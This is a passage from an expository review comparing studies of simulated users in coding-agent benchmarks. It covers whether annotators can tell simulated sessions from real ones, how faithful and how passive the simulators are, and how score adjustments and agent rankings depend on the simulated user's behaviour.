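*SWE-Together* gives a more favorable picture. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 109 programming tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions, keeping only sessions in which they could restore the original code, identify what the user wanted and check the outcome.

The simulator is given the original user's goals and follow-up messages, with conditions for when each message is appropriate. After every turn, it receives a summary of what the agent did, the agent's reply and the changes to the code. It can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask the agent to look at something outside the conversation. By default, it stays silent and the agent continues.

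Four annotators compared simulated sessions with real ones on 52 of the tasks, across three agents, and tried to pick the session with the real user. They picked the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgments (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%). That interval includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the annotators showed no reliable ability to tell the two apart.

This doesn't establish that the sessions were the same. Suppose some simulated sessions give themselves away and the annotators guess on all the others. If the share that gives itself away is $f$, the annotators are right with probability

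$$f + \frac{1-f}{2}$$

They were right 54% of the time, which corresponds to $f = 8\%$. At the upper end of the confidence interval, they would be right 59.5% of the time and $f$ would be 19%, so almost a fifth of the simulated sessions could contain something as revealing as an unexpected patch. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the interval treats all 312 judgments as independent even though each task supplied six of them.

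The simulated developers also asked for different things from the real ones. Wu and colleagues measured how completely the simulator repeated the original requests, giving some requests more weight than others. It scored 0.71 to 0.74, depending on the agent, so more than a quarter of the requested content, by weight, was missing. It scored 0.65 to 0.72 for staying within the original user's scope. Both scores were similar for all seven agents tested, which makes the comparison between agents fairer but doesn't make the simulation more faithful to the real sessions.

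### How both findings can hold

The two teams tested different simulators. Terra wrote its own messages from a profile, whereas the simulator in *SWE-Together* had the original user's later messages in its prompt. A model that mostly reuses a person's requests will sound like that person and has less reason to invent a patch.

The users also differed. *SWE-Together* draws on work in established public software projects, where it is normal for a user to name a faulty function. Doing so would be out of character for a gamer who doesn't want to open a file. An annotator who sees only the conversation may not know which kind of user to expect.

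The teams also measured different things, since the annotators judged which session looked real, while Zhou and colleagues counted how often messages contained code. A short, casual message full of typing errors sounds human but can still tell the agent exactly which line to change. A stiff, overly polite message that says only "it still does not work" sounds less human, but it gives the agent almost no help, which is closer to what the gamer gave.

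The measure of user effort in *SWE-Together* also misses this difference. It counts each explicit correction as 1 and each nudge as 0.2, and a diagnosis offered as a hint counts as a nudge. A complaint that the program is still broken therefore counts five times as much as a hint about the faulty call, though the hint saves the agent far more work.

### A simulator that helps too little

A simulator that sticks closely to old messages can also fail to react when a new agent makes new mistakes. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested this in *SWE-WhatIf* on 89 recorded sessions, 65 of them from *SWE-Together*. They reran the *SWE-Together* simulator on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and compared it with their own simulator and two others.

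The simulator works from a list of the user's intents, each with conditions for raising it and criteria for satisfying it. In one real session, the user asked for a small change to a command, then for a review of the code. The review suggested adding a short explanatory message, and the user asked for that too. In the replays, the simulated user asked for the message only if the new agent's review suggested it. The simulator sees the whole conversation, including every command the agent runs and its result, which a real user might only skim.

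The researchers replayed each session with two versions of an agent. One had instructions to repeat actions the real user had objected to, such as committing code too early, and the other to avoid them. A good simulator should make the second agent look better. With the new simulator, the second agent did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23, a win rate of 66.3% when ties count as half. With the *SWE-Together* simulator, its win rate was 55.6%, which was not significantly above chance.

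The *SWE-Together* simulator was too passive at least once in 96.1% of its replays, usually because it let the agent carry on where the real user had stepped in. The new simulator was too passive at least once in 5.6% of its replays. A language model assigned these labels, which agreed reasonably well with those of one researcher. However, the new simulator asked for work that the real user had never requested, such as another round of checks, in 52.2% of its replays.

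Another model, GPT-6 Luna, also tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. Its result for the *SWE-Together* simulator was 47.8 points from chance, so it was presumably right about 98% of the time, while the four human annotators were right 54% of the time. These results are compatible, since a simulator can fool people without fooling a careful model. The conditions also differed, because the GPT-6 Luna test used a different model as the simulator and an agent told to repeat its mistakes.

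Kim and colleagues score an agent by the percentage of goals it meets, $s$, adjusted for the number of messages after the opening request:

$$s \times \frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{sim}}+1}$$

Suppose the real user sent five such messages and the agent meets 80% of the goals. The score is 80 if the simulated user also sends five messages, but 240 if it sends a single message containing the whole repair. A shorter conversation raises the agent's score, even though it could equally result from an over-helpful simulated user. The researchers acknowledge that counting messages only approximates effort.

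### People judge replays of their own sessions

In the same study, 16 people supplied one of their own coding sessions and read replays of it with three different agents, each up to three turns long. Participants said that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like something they would write, 38% only partly did, and 13% did not. Thirteen of the 16 agreed that the simulator worded its messages as they would, and 13 agreed that it asked for things and reacted as they would. The second question is more relevant to how much help the simulator gives the agent, but it doesn't separate help from other behavior.

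These judges have an advantage over outside annotators because they know their own working habits. Five found their simulated version wordier or more formal than they were, and three said it kept insisting on something they would have dropped. But they compared the simulation with what they thought they would have done, and nobody had them work with the new agents to check.

After reading the replays, 14 of the 16 participants ranked the three agents differently from how they had predicted, and ten changed their first choice. These numbers are close to what chance would produce. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so if the second ranking had nothing to do with the first, about 13 participants would change their order and about 11 their first choice. The replays clearly didn't confirm the participants' predictions, but the changes don't show whether the new rankings were better.

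### Whether the rankings of agents change

None of the three studies compared real and simulated users on the same agents and tasks, so the evidence about how simulation affects scores is mostly indirect. Wu and colleagues ranked seven models, with Claude Opus 4.8 first at 63% of runs solved and MiniMax-2.7 last at 40%. The better models also drew fewer corrections, but that would happen with almost any simulator that objects to faulty work. The researchers didn't check the ranking against real developers.

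Kim and colleagues compared their ranking of five models with Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions. The two rankings disagreed on the order of one of the ten pairs of models, while the *SWE-Together* leaderboard disagreed with Agent Arena on two. A difference of one pair is weak evidence for favoring either simulator, and the models ran with different settings on each leaderboard.

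Better evidence that the user's behavior matters comes from dividing their 58 tasks into groups. A detailed opening request states more than two of the user's criteria. A reactive request is one that the user makes only if something happens during the work, such as a failed test. These are the average scores after the adjustment for messages:

| Tasks | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
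|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed opening request (26) | 78.1 | 65.8 | 70.5 |
| Brief opening request (32) | 76.4 | 87.9 | 90.7 |
| No reactive requests (35) | 86.3 | 70.6 | 79.4 |
| Some reactive requests (23) | 63.2 | 89.2 | 85.0 |

GPT-6 Sol scored highest when the user gave the details at the start or had no reactive requests, but both Claude models beat it in the other two groups. Each model attempted each task only once, and the tasks may differ in other ways, so the exact scores are uncertain.

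A simulated user can move a task from one of these groups to the other. In a session recorded by Zhou and colleagues, a real user described a house-hunting app for Kenya and only later gave its name and asked for a backend and deployment on a particular service. The simulated user supplied all of this in its first reply to the agent. If simulators do this often, they could favor GPT-6 Sol over the Claude models, even when every message sounds like one a person would write.
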